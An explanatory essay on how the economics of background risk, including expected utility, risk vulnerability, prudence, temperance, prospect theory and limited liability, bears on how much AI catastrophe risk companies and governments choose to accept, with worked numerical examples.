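# How belief in other catastrophes affects the AI risks that companies and governments accept

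## What does it mean to gamble while already in danger?

Economists use the term "background risk" for a danger that a decision maker already faces and cannot avoid by turning down the choice at hand. For example, a household deciding how to invest its savings may also lose its wages in a recession. The recession is a background risk because the household's choice of shares doesn't affect whether it happens. Economists have worked out in some detail how background risk should change a person's willingness to take other risks, mostly in financial decisions such as choosing investments, insurance or an occupation. The companies and governments that build the most capable AI systems now face the same question. Many of their leaders believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and that the world faces grave dangers even without AI.

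In a simplified version of the decision, a company or government can either develop and deploy a more powerful AI system or hold back. If it goes ahead, the system may bring large benefits, but it also causes a catastrophe with probability p. Whatever the actor decides, some other catastrophe strikes over the same period with probability b. The worst catastrophes of either kind are existential catastrophes, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) defines as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

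In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes this decision as someone who has to make it. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he lists loss of control over AI systems and their use in bioterrorism among the dangers. He also warns that holding back could leave the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers, and he proposes to keep building it, but more slowly.

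Some people close to the work put the danger from AI well above zero. A senior Anthropic researcher estimated a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans", CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the period as the next ten years. That estimate covers everything any developer might do in a decade. An actor making one decision about one system needs the p for that decision, which would normally be smaller.

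### Two opposing intuitions

It seems natural to think that someone already exposed to one danger should avoid taking on another. A family whose main earner may lose a job next month does not put its savings into a speculative share. Gollier and Pratt (1996) called one form of this caution "risk vulnerability" in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*. Economists call a related preference for keeping two risks apart "temperance".

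The forum post *On extinction risk over time and AI* applies the cautious view to human survival. If humanity accepts a risk of extinction once because the arguments seem good, it can do so again, and the risks add up. The post compares this to playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette, with a large prize for each round survived. With a one-in-six chance of dying each round, the odds of surviving all hundred are about one in 83 million. The post makes an exception for AI that convincingly lowers the overall risk of extinction. A commenter replied that the whole dispute is about this exception, because success with AI may end the need for further gambles.

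The opposite intuition is that someone who will probably lose everything anyway has little to lose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known recent version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and Russian roulette, and compares it instead to a heart patient's choice about surgery. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, which adds up over time. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk of death but, if it works, gives the patient many more years of life. On this view, every available path is risky, including going without superintelligence.

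*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion with a different argument. Biotechnology may advance until one capable fanatic could end humankind, and the higher that risk, the less risk a superintelligence can add.

These two arguments are easily confused, but they support different conclusions. Bostrom's patient has a reason to accept the operation because it treats the disease. In the biotechnology argument, AI does nothing to reduce the danger from biotechnology. A likely disaster leaves less for AI to destroy but also less for it to improve, so the argument bears on how much AI matters and gives little reason either to build it or not. The paper uses this argument to call for more work on biotechnology.

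### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard rule for comparing risky options. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, that measures how strongly the decision maker prefers it. An option's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the option is chosen. Under the theory, the decision maker should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

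The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, with a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it means a soaking (0) if it rains and a dry, unencumbered walk (10) if it does not. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Two people who agree on the odds and on the ranking of outcomes can therefore rightly choose differently because they disagree about *how much* better one outcome is than another, as happens in much of the disagreement over AI risk.

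The theory sets a standard for how people should choose, given what they believe and value. It often fails to predict what they do choose, but according to the encyclopedia, those failures do not settle whether the standard is right. A belief can cause a decision without justifying it. For example, a belief that a rival is close behind may give a company a sound reason to accept more risk from AI, or it may simply frighten managers into cutting a month of safety tests that, by their own estimates, they should run.

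### Why a bent curve means caution

Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper could not, even though the ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average. He explained that each further ducat adds less utility than the one before. A graph of utility against wealth therefore rises but gradually flattens, a shape mathematicians call concave.

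Concave utility produces risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. Suppose that utility is the square root of wealth and that someone owns 10,000 dollars, which gives a utility of 100. A coin toss for 1,000 dollars would leave the person with either 9,000 or 11,000 dollars, for a utility of about 94.87 or 104.88. The average is 99.87, which is below 100 because the loss lowers utility more than the gain raises it. The person therefore turns down a fair bet, and would pay up to about 25 dollars to avoid it. The HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* calls this amount the risk premium, the most that an agent would give up to have the average for certain.

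The standard gauge of this caution is the Arrow–Pratt measure, which the statistician John Pratt set out in 1964 in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*:

r(w) = −u''(w)/u'(w)

Here w is wealth, u'(w) is the slope of the utility curve at that wealth, and u''(w) is the rate at which the slope changes. On a concave curve the slope falls as wealth rises, so u'' is negative and the minus sign makes r positive. Utility has no natural unit, so doubling every utility changes no choices. It does double u'', but it also doubles u', so dividing one by the other cancels the effect. For the square root, r(w) is 1/(2w), so someone with 100,000 dollars would pay only about 2.50 dollars to escape the same coin toss.

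Pratt thought that many people would want their r to fall in this way. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970) report in *Another Type of Risk Aversion* that people feel they ought to pay less to insure against a given risk the more they own. They also point out that r describes the bend of the curve at only one level of wealth, so it is a good guide only to small bets around that level. Someone who would pay 130 dollars to insure against a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 might well pay more than 260 to insure against the same chance of losing 2,000. For a loss as large as an AI catastrophe, the shape of the whole curve matters, down to the bottom.

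The other danger matters because utility depends on everything the decision maker ends up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) notes that, strictly speaking, a monetary outcome must describe a person's total fortune. The household with the shares therefore has to value a loss on them both with its wages still coming in and with its wages gone, and weight the two cases. Without wages, it is on a steeper part of the utility curve, where each dollar matters more. The recession therefore still affects the comparison, even though it is equally likely whatever the household buys.

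It is harder to say whether background risk makes people more or less willing to gamble. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, sum up the literature with the words "it depends". They contrast this with having a fallback after a bad result, which always makes behaviour less risk-averse. The classic example is limited liability, which Adam Smith complained about in 1776. A project that gains or loses 100 with equal chance is worth nothing on average, but if bankruptcy caps the owner's loss at 20, it is worth 40 to the owner. The owner gambles more because somebody else bears the rest of the loss. Some people who seem to have "little to lose" probably have a fallback like this. Nobody has one for extinction, although a company's shareholders have one for many ordinary losses.

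### When two dangers are independent

Two dangers are independent if learning that one has struck doesn't change the probability that the other will. Their probabilities then multiply. If p is 5% and b is 10%, there is a 0.5% chance that both catastrophes strike and an 85.5% chance (0.95 × 0.90) that neither does.

b must also be the same whether or not the actor builds the system. The example of the household and the recession meets both conditions fairly well.

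With AI, either condition can fail. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that may not itself threaten humanity's survival but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is a plausible example. It could raise the risk of a nuclear exchange and also lead AI developers to rush or skip safety tests. The first condition would then fail, because p would be high in the same futures as b. The second condition fails whenever AI changes the other danger. A system that is good at biology might help stop a pandemic or help someone start one, so the decision to build it is partly a decision about b.

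### How much AI risk is acceptable

The probability b covers a whole period, so it means little until somebody says how long the period is. For many dangers it is easier to begin with the hazard rate h, the chance per year that the danger strikes. If h stays constant, then over T years

b = 1 − (1 − h)^T

A hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century. At 1% a year, the figures are 9.6% and 63%. Dangers that accumulate like this for as long as the world stays vulnerable are called state risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes them from step risks, or transition risks, which the world runs once, when it takes a particular step. Bostrom's patient faces a state risk from the diseased heart and a transition risk from the operation. Actors can also use different values of h, the yearly hazard, without disagreeing about any fact,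 because they count different outcomes as the catastrophe. A government that fears a nuclear attack will count its own destruction, which is more likely in any given year than human extinction.

What remains is the threshold. The acceptable AI risk, p*, is the largest probability of AI catastrophe at which the gamble is still worth taking, given the actor's values and beliefs. Bostrom tabulates thresholds of this sort under nearly the same name, "acceptable AI-risk". Leave the other danger out for a moment. Call the step up in utility from holding back to a successful AI system the gain, and the step down from holding back to catastrophe the loss. Building has the higher expected utility when (1 − p) × gain exceeds p × loss, which gives

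p* = gain / (gain + loss)

An actor for whom the gain is as large as the loss should accept any risk up to 50%. One who counts the loss of all future generations, and so puts the loss at 99 times the gain, should stop at 1%. Risk aversion works through the same fraction. Suppose that success would make the world four times as rich and catastrophe would leave it with nothing. If utility simply equals wealth, the gain is 3, the loss is 1, and p* is 75%. With square-root utility the gain shrinks to 1 and p* falls to 50%. (Treating extinction as mere poverty is of course far too kind to the gamble.)

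Whether a higher b raises or lowers p* depends on the kind of danger. Some dangers, such as a deep recession or a contained war, leave survivors worse off, so the actor has to judge the AI gamble from a poorer and less certain position. Others, such as the worst engineered pandemics, could end everything, and in futures where they strike, neither the gain nor the loss from AI matters. Successful AI would remove some dangers, and escaping them is part of the gain from AI. The danger may also be a rival's AI, in which case holding back does not keep the world free of AI risk, because someone else may take that risk anyway.

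A different one of these descriptions can fit the same threat as beliefs about AI change. A pandemic that could kill everyone is a reason to accept more AI risk if the new system would probably prevent it, but not if the system would make no difference. An official who cites pandemics as a reason to build AI faster has therefore left out the premise the argument depends on, which is how likely the AI is to stop one.

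## When does an unrelated risk make a decision maker more cautious?

Economists have mostly studied background risks that leave people poorer, such as a recession. They have found fairly broad conditions under which such a risk makes people more cautious about other risks.

A coin flip is enough to show the effect. Suppose that utility is the natural logarithm of wealth and that someone owns 100. (On this curve the Arrow–Pratt measure r is 1/w, twice its value for the square root.) The flip costs this person 40 on tails and pays an amount g on heads. With no other risk around, accepting and refusing are equally good when

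½ ln 60 + ½ ln(100 + g) = ln 100

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the numbers, so 60 × (100 + g) must equal 100 × 100, and g is about 67.

Now give the same person a background risk that adds or removes 50 with equal chance, independently of the coin. Refusing the flip leaves 150 or 50. Accepting it leaves 110 or 10 after tails, and 150 + g or 50 + g after heads, each with a chance of one in four. The two choices are equally good when

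110 × 10 × (150 + g) × (50 + g) = (150 × 50)²

The right-hand side is 56,250,000, so (150 + g)(50 + g) has to be about 51,136, which makes g about 132. The person now wants a prize nearly twice as large, even though the background risk averages zero and is unrelated to the coin.

The background risk also lowers p*, the largest acceptable probability of loss. Here the prize is fixed at 100 and the chance of tails varies. Without the background risk, winning raises utility by 0.693 and losing lowers it by 0.511, so p* is 0.693 / (0.693 + 0.511), or about 58%. With the background risk, the gain is 0.805 and the loss is 0.960, so p* is about 46%. It falls because the background risk increases the loss by a larger proportion than the gain.

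How much faster depends heavily on the size of the background risk:

| Background risk (plus or minus) | Smallest acceptable prize for risking 40 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67 |
| 10 | 68 |
| 20 | 71 |
| 30 | 78 |
| 40 | 92 |
| 50 | 132 |
| 59 | about 500 |

A background risk of 10 or 20 hardly matters. The large increases come from the outcome where both risks go badly, which leaves the person with 10 in the case worked above and 1 in the last row.

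### Folding the background risk into the utility curve

The general method is to treat the background risk as a change in the person's utility curve. Call the background risk e. Someone with utility u and wealth w, who does not yet know how e will turn out, has an expected utility of

v(w) = E[u(w + e)]

where E stands for the average over the possible values of e. Faced with any other independent gamble, this person chooses exactly as someone would who had the utility curve v and no background risk. So the question is whether v is more risk averse than u.

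Pratt's 1964 paper contains the theorem needed here, which Curello and colleagues restate. One person turns down every gamble that another turns down in favour of a sure amount, whatever the amount, exactly when the first person's r is at least as high at every level of wealth. For v the measure is

r_v(w) = −E[u''(w + e)] / E[u'(w + e)]

This is an average of r over the levels of wealth that the background risk could produce, weighted by the slope of the utility curve at each level. In the example, r is 1/150 if the background risk turns out well and 1/50 if it turns out badly. The curve is three times as steep in the bad case, so that case gets three quarters of the weight, and r_v is 1/60, compared with 1/100 without the background risk. A person with 100 and this background risk is therefore as cautious about small gambles as a person with 60 and no background risk.

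Even with equal weights, the average would rise to 1/75, because r climbs faster as wealth falls than it drops as wealth rises. The steeper slope at low wealth raises the average further by giving more weight to the cautious cases. The argument works for any curve on which r falls at a slowing rate as wealth rises. In *Variance Vulnerability, Background Risks, and Mean-Variance Preferences*, Eichner and Wagener (2003) trace this condition to Gollier and Pratt.

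The condition is plausible as a broad description, because a risk-averse person's r can never go below zero and so cannot keep falling faster and faster. It could still be concave over some range of wealth. Gollier and Kimball (2018) observe in *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Economic Effects of Risk* that r has the required convex shape for all the familiar utility functions, but economists chose those functions largely because they are easy to work with.

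The exponential utility curve, u(w) = −exp(−aw), is a borderline case. Its absolute risk aversion, r, equals a at every level of wealth, so any weighted average of r is also a, and the background risk doesn't change any decision.

### Prudence and temperance

For small background risks, the effect depends on the third and fourth derivatives of utility. Let e have an average of zero and a small variance σ². A standard Taylor expansion gives

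E[u'(w + e)] ≈ u' + ½σ²u'''

E[u''(w + e)] ≈ u'' + ½σ²u''''

It helps to define two more ratios in the style of Pratt's r. Absolute prudence is P = −u'''/u'' and absolute temperance is T = −u''''/u'''. Dividing the second line by the first and dropping the smallest terms leaves

r_v ≈ r + ½σ² × r × P × (T − r)

For a prudent person (u''' above zero, so P is positive), a small, fair background risk therefore raises risk aversion exactly when T is greater than r. When u''' is positive, the background risk makes each extra dollar more valuable on average, including the dollars a gamble might win, which by itself would make the person bolder. When u'''' is negative, the background risk also makes the utility curve bend more sharply, which makes the person more cautious. Risk aversion rises only if this second effect outweighs the first.

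With log utility, r is 1/w, P is 2/w and T is 3/w, so the condition holds at every level of wealth. For the background risk of 50, the formula gives an r_v of 0.015. This is somewhat below the exact value of 0.0167 because the formula assumes a small risk, and 50 is not small for someone who owns 100.

Keenan and Snow (2003), in *Locally Greater Vulnerability to Background Risk*, show that when two people face the same small, fair risk, the one with the higher value of rP(T − r) has the larger increase in risk aversion. On curves where r is γ/w for some constant γ (log utility has γ = 1), this index is 2γ(1 + γ)/w³, so a person with half the wealth has eight times the index. The index also equals the rate at which u'''/u', a common measure of downside risk aversion, falls as wealth rises. Building on this link, Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Le Courtois (2014), in *Decreasing downside risk aversion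 and background risk*, find that a background risk can raise aversion to other risks in general only if downside risk aversion falls with wealth, and that a stricter version of this condition is sufficient.

In *Putting Risk in its Proper Place*, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2005) define prudence and temperance through simple choices, which are more intuitive than fourth derivatives. Someone who owns 100 chooses between two coin flips. In the first, heads brings one harm and tails brings the other. In the second, heads brings neither harm and tails brings both. A prudent person prefers the first flip when one harm is a sure loss and the other is a fair risk. A temperate person prefers it when both harms are fair, independent risks. The table uses a sure loss of 40, a risk of plus or minus 40 and a risk of plus or minus 50. Its last column gives the sure wealth that a person with log utility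 would accept in exchange for each flip.

| Choice | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss and risk, apart | 60 | 50 or 150 | 72.1 |
| Sure loss and risk, together | 100 | 10 or 110 | 57.6 |
| Two risks, apart | 60 or 140 | 50 or 150 | 89.1 |
| Two risks, together | 100 | 10, 90, 110 or 190 | 81.2 |

The two options in each pair have the same average and variance, so someone who judged risks by those two numbers alone would be indifferent between them. But the log-utility owner would give up almost 8 to keep the two fair risks apart.

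Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger prove that a person makes the prudent choice for every possible loss and risk exactly when u''' is never negative, and the temperate choice for every pair of fair risks exactly when u'''' is never positive. The proof uses the "pain" of a fair risk, meaning how much the risk lowers expected utility. For someone who is prudent and temperate, this pain shrinks as wealth rises, but more and more slowly. A second fair risk can raise or lower the person's wealth. Losing wealth increases the pain of the first risk by more than gaining the same amount reduces it, so the first risk is more painful on average when the second is present.

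Temperance alone doesn't make people more careful when they face a background risk. A person with exponential utility is temperate and would pay to keep the two risks apart, yet a background risk doesn't change which gambles this person accepts, because it makes losses more painful and gains more welcome in the same proportion. The preference for separating two risks with no expected gain depends only on the pain they cause, but the decision to take a gamble with something to win depends on that pain relative to the value of the prize. A negative fourth derivative is therefore not enough, and T has to exceed r.

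### Three conditions, one inside another

A larger background risk makes a decision maker more cautious only under stronger conditions. Economists proposed three such conditions in less than ten years. The conditions differ mainly in which background risks they cover.

John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser proposed proper risk aversion in 1987. A person's risk aversion is proper if a risk that is undesirable on its own never becomes attractive when the person must also bear another independent, undesirable risk. A risk is undesirable here if it lowers expected utility, which it can do even if it gains money on average. For example, a coin flip that loses 40 or wins 60 gains 10 on average, but someone with log utility and wealth of 100 would pay about 2 to avoid it. If they have to take it anyway, adding a second, independent flip on the same terms is as bad for them as losing another 9 or so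 for certain.

*Standard Risk Aversion* (Kimball, 1993) covers a wider class of background risks, those that make a small loss of wealth more painful, meaning that they raise the expected slope E[u'(w + e)]. A person's risk aversion is standard if every such risk also makes every undesirable independent risk more painful. Kimball proved that, for anyone who is risk averse and prefers more wealth to less, this property holds exactly when neither r nor P rises as wealth increases, which an economist can check in a line or two. The paper also shows that a person with standard risk aversion who has to face an undesirable risk puts less money into a risky security with an independent return.

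Falling r is equivalent to P ≥ r, and falling P is equivalent to T ≥ P, so Kimball's requirement is T ≥ P ≥ r. The coin flip illustrates Gollier and Kimball's proof for unfair or zero-mean background risks. The background risk of 50 raises the expected slope to 1/75, which is the slope at a wealth of 75, so it affects the slope as much as a sure loss of 25 would. It raises the expected bend to the level at a wealth of about 67, as a sure loss of about 33 would. When T ≥ P, the sure loss that matches the bend is at least as large as the one that matches the slope. So r_v must be at least as high as r at a wealth of 75, which is at least as high as r at 100 because r falls with wealth. In this example, r_v is 1/60, r at 75 is 1/75, and r at 100 is 1/100.

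In 1996, Gollier and Pratt proposed a weaker condition, risk vulnerability, which covers only background risks that are unfair or have an average of zero. Equivalently, it requires that no such background risk can make an undesirable independent risk desirable. They had earlier called the idea "weak properness" in *Weak Proper Risk Aversion And The Tempering Effect of Background Risk*. Whether a risk is undesirable depends on who bears it, but whether it is unfair does not. For example, someone who owned 150 and had log utility would take the flip that loses 40 or wins 60. One can therefore test how a given background risk affects a person at every level of wealth at once under risk vulnerability, while the two older conditions require treating each starting wealth separately.

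For background risks with an average of zero, Gollier and Kimball derive an exact test of vulnerability. At every wealth w, and for every gain or loss x,

u'(w + x) × [r(w + x) − r(w)] ≥ x × u'(w) × r'(w)

The background risk raises r_v above r when the left-hand side, averaged over the possible values of x, is positive. For this to be true of every zero-mean risk, the left-hand side must never fall below some straight line through the origin, and the right-hand side is the only line that can meet this condition. With log utility, the inequality requires the utility curve to be steeper at every lower wealth and flatter at every higher one, which is always true. For the result to extend to background risks that lose money on average, r must also never rise with wealth.

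The test can be tedious for other curves, so simpler sufficient conditions are useful. One is Kimball's T ≥ P ≥ r, and another is that r falls at a slowing rate. Gollier and Pratt add a weaker condition, that r falls with wealth and r'' is at least r' × r. Since r' is negative, r'' can be slightly negative too, so r can fall at a slightly increasing rate.

A coin flip that loses 40 shows how the three conditions fit together. If it serves as the background risk, the size of its prize decides which of them apply to the log-utility owner of 100:

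| Condition | Background risks covered | Largest prize covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk vulnerability | Zero or negative average | 40 |
| Proper risk aversion | Undesirable | 67 |
| Standard risk aversion | Raise the expected slope | 200 |

A risk-averse person finds every unfair risk undesirable, and if r falls with wealth, every undesirable risk raises the expected slope. Each row therefore includes the background risks of the row above it. A condition that covers more background risks is harder to satisfy, so standard risk aversion implies proper risk aversion, which implies risk vulnerability. All three conditions cover pairs of fair risks, so they also imply temperance, as Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger point out. The curves with r = γ/w, including the logarithm and the square root, satisfy all three.

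Even a favorable background risk can make people more cautious if it carries a serious chance of loss. In the last row, the background flip loses 40 or wins 180, an average gain of 70, and the log-utility owner would gladly take it. Yet until the coin lands, the flip raises r_v from 0.010 to about 0.014.

### When an existing danger gets worse

All of this compares having a background risk with having none. Companies and governments more often learn that a danger they already faced is larger than they thought, which Eichner and Wagener rightly treat as a different problem. Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Schlesinger (1994) had already studied it in *Changes in Background Risk and Risk Taking Behavior*, which *Econometrica* published in 1996. They consider two kinds of deterioration. First-degree deterioration means that the chance of ending up below any given level of wealth rises or stays the same.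 Second-degree deterioration also allows the outcomes to spread further apart around the same average. They argue that either kind should make people more cautious about independent risks, and they work out what preferences people must have for this always to happen.

The requirements are severe, and it is no longer enough for P to exceed r at each level of wealth. For a first-degree deterioration, the lowest P across the wealth levels that the background risk can produce must be at least as high as the highest r across those levels. For a spread, the lowest T must be at least as high as the highest r. Such comparisons across wealth levels come from a stronger measure of risk aversion that Stephen Ross proposed in 1981.

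Log utility often fails the first-degree requirement. Since P is 2/w and r is 1/w, it meets the requirement only if the best outcome is no more than twice the worst, and the background risk in the example leaves the person with 150 or 50. Suppose the good outcome falls from 150 to 120. The person is worse off, but r_v falls from 0.0167 to 0.0166. A dollar now matters more in the good outcome than it did before, so the average gives more weight to that outcome, where the person is less averse to risk. The change is tiny here, but the next section covers larger reversals. Still, news that an existing danger has grown is a weaker reason to predict caution than the arrival of a new danger.

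Eichner and Wagener recover a simple rule by restricting the risks instead of the preferences. If all the risks follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), standard risk aversion is again enough to ensure that a larger variance in the background risk reduces risk taking. A convex r is also enough. But a normal distribution allows unlimited losses, and log utility is undefined for wealth of zero or less, so the rule does not cover log utility.

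### What the results assume

The theorems fit a household's money well. Their assumptions matter a great deal for other dangers, as we can see by changing the example of the coin flip with a background risk of 50.

The result that an unrelated risk makes people more cautious assumes that all outcomes lie on a single scale and that the background risk adds or removes the same amount however the gamble turns out. If the background risk instead multiplies whatever the person ends up with by 0.5 or 1.5, someone who refuses the flip faces the same risk as before, since they end up with 50 or 150. But with log utility, a multiplier shifts the expected utility of every choice by the same amount, so the smallest acceptable prize falls from 132 back to 67. Many large dangers look more like a multiplier, because a war or a depression takes a share of what a country has. Other dangers aren't on the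 same scale as the gamble. Gollier and Kimball cite work on people who face risks to both their health and their money, where a health risk makes them more careful with money only under a further condition on how the two interact.

Something must also be left after every combination of losses. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger choose risks that keep wealth positive wherever preferences require it, and Keenan and Snow consider only risks within a fixed range. In the coin flip, a background risk of 60 would leave nothing if both losses occurred. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no prize would be large enough to make the flip acceptable. Dangers that could end everything therefore need to be analyzed separately.

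Whether the background risk is independent of the coin flip matters even more. If the background risk always goes badly on tails and well on heads, the prize has to be 600 for the decision maker to accept the flip. If the risk always goes well on tails and badly on heads, it works as insurance, and a prize of about 18 is enough.

The actor must also be unable to change the background risk. If taking the flip removed the background risk, the person would accept a prize of only 25 for risking 40, since 60 × 125 equals 150 × 50. The flip would then be worth taking even though it loses money on average, because it removes the background risk.

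Finally, the derivation assumes expected utility. Freeman (2017), in *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility*, notes that the known conditions on utility curves come from that theory, and studies an alternative in which an outcome's weight also depends on its rank among the others. The definitions of prudence and temperance still apply outside expected utility, because Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger state them as choices. The function v is harder to apply there, since it requires a person to combine the coin flip with the background risk and weigh all four outcomes. Someone who considers the flip alone will still ask for 67, however large the other danger is, and only experiments can show how common such people are.

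## When does an unrelated risk make a decision maker bolder?

The log-utility decision maker with wealth of 100 wants a larger prize for risking 40 when also facing a background risk of 50. Some other decision makers accept a smaller prize when they face the same background risk. Gollier and Kimball describe such results as paradoxes that economists resolve by restricting the shape of the utility curve. The paradoxes return if the curve has a different shape, if the person does not follow expected utility, or if somebody else absorbs the worst losses. A very large background risk can make it unreasonable to refuse a gamble that gains money on average.

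### A kink in the utility curve

Suppose someone needs $100 to cover the year's bills. Each dollar up to $100 adds one unit of utility, and each dollar beyond that adds half a unit. The utility curve is two straight lines that meet at a kink at $100. The curve is steeper below the kink, so this person is risk averse.

If the person has exactly 100 and no background risk, a loss of 40 counts in full and a prize counts at half value, so the smallest acceptable prize is 80. Suppose the person also faces a background risk of plus or minus 50. If it turns out well, they have 150 and stay above the kink however the coin lands, so the loss and the prize both count at half value. If it turns out badly, they have 50, and any prize up to 50 leaves them below the kink, so both count in full. The loss and the prize have equal weight in either case, so the smallest acceptable prize falls to 40. A background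 risk of plus or minus 20 lowers it only to 60.

The background risk still makes this person worse off, lowering expected utility by 12.5 units. It makes them bolder because all of their risk aversion comes from the kink, and the background risk moves them away from it. A smooth utility curve can have the same effect on small gambles if r, the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion, peaks at the person's current wealth. Background risk replaces r at that wealth with an average of r over other levels of wealth, where it is lower.

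Someone with the same curve who starts with 150 becomes more cautious instead. They accept a prize of 40 without the background risk but ask for 60 with it, because they may end up exactly at the kink. A kink therefore predicts boldness only in people who are already close to it, such as a household that can only just pay its bills.

Gollier and Kimball prove a related result about risks that people choose. Access to a new risky investment makes investors at every wealth level more averse to other small, independent risks if and only if r is convex. If r is concave, the new investment makes them bolder.

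### Independent risks that partly cancel

Background risk can make people bolder without any kink if their preferences don't follow expected utility theory. Quiggin (2003), in *Background risk in generalized expected utility theory*, showed that for a wide range of such risk-averse preferences, independent risks are complements, meaning that bearing one makes the other more attractive.

This can happen under a simple form of rank-dependent utility, which values a gamble at the average result you would get by drawing from it twice and keeping the worse draw. With a coin flip, the worse outcome gets three quarters of the weight, so someone who risks losing 40 needs a prize of 120.

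With a background risk of plus or minus 50, the smallest acceptable prize falls to 70. Under the rule, a gamble is worth its average minus a penalty for its spread. The penalty is half the expected gap between two draws. It is 25 for the background risk alone and 27.5 for the flip with a prize of 70, but only 40 for the two together, because good luck in one often offsets bad luck in the other. Accepting the flip therefore adds 15 to both the penalty and the average, which leaves the person indifferent.

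With log utility, by contrast, two independent risks cost more together than they do separately.

The smaller prize is enough only if the person merges the two risks. Someone who instead works out what the flip is worth after each result of the background risk, and then applies the rule to the background risk, would still ask for 120. The prediction that a background risk makes people bolder therefore depends on how they combine risks as well as on how much they dislike them.

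### People who feel they are already losing

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, gives another reason for boldness. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their current position, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Each additional dollar gained or lost also matters less than the one before. The curve relating money to perceived value is therefore concave for gains, which makes people cautious, and convex for losses, which makes them seek risk.

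For example, let a gain of x be worth √x and a loss of x be worth −2√x, and leave out the theory's adjustments to probabilities. A person at the reference point would need a prize of 160 to risk losing 40 on a coin flip. Suppose instead that the person has already lost 100 and still judges outcomes against what they had before, so their current position is worth −20. Losing another 40 would lower this only to about −23.7, while winning about 33 would raise it to about −16.3. They would therefore accept the flip for a prize of about 33, even though it loses money on average.

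The effect depends on the reference point. A danger that has not yet struck makes a decision maker bolder only if they already count the loss as suffered, as a country's leaders might if they believed a rival was about to overtake them. Someone who has come to regard the danger as normal would be back at the reference point and would ask for 160. Prospect theory describes how people behave but does not justify it. The convex curve also makes larger losses feel less bad relative to their size. In this example, losing 10,000 feels only ten times as bad as losing 100.

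Background risk also smooths the kink that loss aversion creates at the reference point. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) study a coin flip that loses $10 or wins $11, which many people refuse. They find that a person with typical prospect-theory preferences would accept it if they took into account a modest, independent background risk that they also face.

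### A floor under losses

Limited liability limits how much a firm's owners can lose, which gives them an incentive to gamble, and background risk can strengthen that incentive. Suppose a firm has assets of 150 and debts of 100, and its owners keep whatever remains after the debts and care only about their average return. If a coin flip risks 40, the firm stays solvent even if it loses, so the owners need a prize of at least 40 to accept.

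Now suppose the firm's assets also rise or fall by 50 with equal chance. If they fall, the firm has just enough to pay its debts, so the owners' stake is worth nothing. In that case the owners would lose nothing if they lost the flip, but would still get the whole prize if they won. The smallest prize they would accept therefore falls to 20.

At a prize of 30, the flip loses 5 on average, with the owners gaining 5 and the creditors losing 10. The background risk has made the owners bolder by making it more likely that the creditors will bear the loss. Creditors who foresee this will try to limit what the firm can do, so the argument is strongest where nobody can watch or restrain the decision maker.

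Political leaders can have a similar incentive in war. In 1994, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke modelled a leader who knows more about the war than the public does. The public can punish the leader mainly by removing them from office. A leader who expects to lose office after a poor settlement has little more to lose personally from a worse defeat, but a late victory might save the job. The leader may therefore keep fighting when a fully informed public would want peace. Downs and Rocke called this "gambling for resurrection".

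Suppose a settlement would leave the country 10 units worse off, while fighting on has a 20% chance of a victory that leaves it 20 units better off and an 80% chance of a defeat that leaves it 40 units worse off. Fighting on would leave the country 28 units worse off on average, so it should settle. But if the leader has a 5% chance of staying in office after a settlement, would certainly stay after a victory and would certainly lose office after a defeat, fighting on raises the leader's chance of staying to 20%.

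The incentive to gamble depends on the punishment having a limit. If a heavier defeat also meant prison or death, the leader would have more to lose. The leader must also care much more about staying in office than about the country. An AI company close to bankruptcy could face the same incentive, since its owners would lose only their stake whether or not a disastrous release caused the failure. That limit protects only the owners, so it gives the rest of society no reason to accept the gamble.

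### When background noise settles the choice

A large background risk can also favor a gamble even when losses have no floor and the decision maker's preferences are ordinary. The argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every possible target and more likely to reach at least one. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives the example of two tickets on a fair coin. One pays 1 dollar on heads and the other pays 2 dollars on tails. The tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but it is just as likely to pay at least 1 dollar and more likely to pay at least 2, so it dominates. Anyone who prefers more money to less and judges the tickets only by the probabilities of their payoffs should choose it, whatever their attitude to risk.

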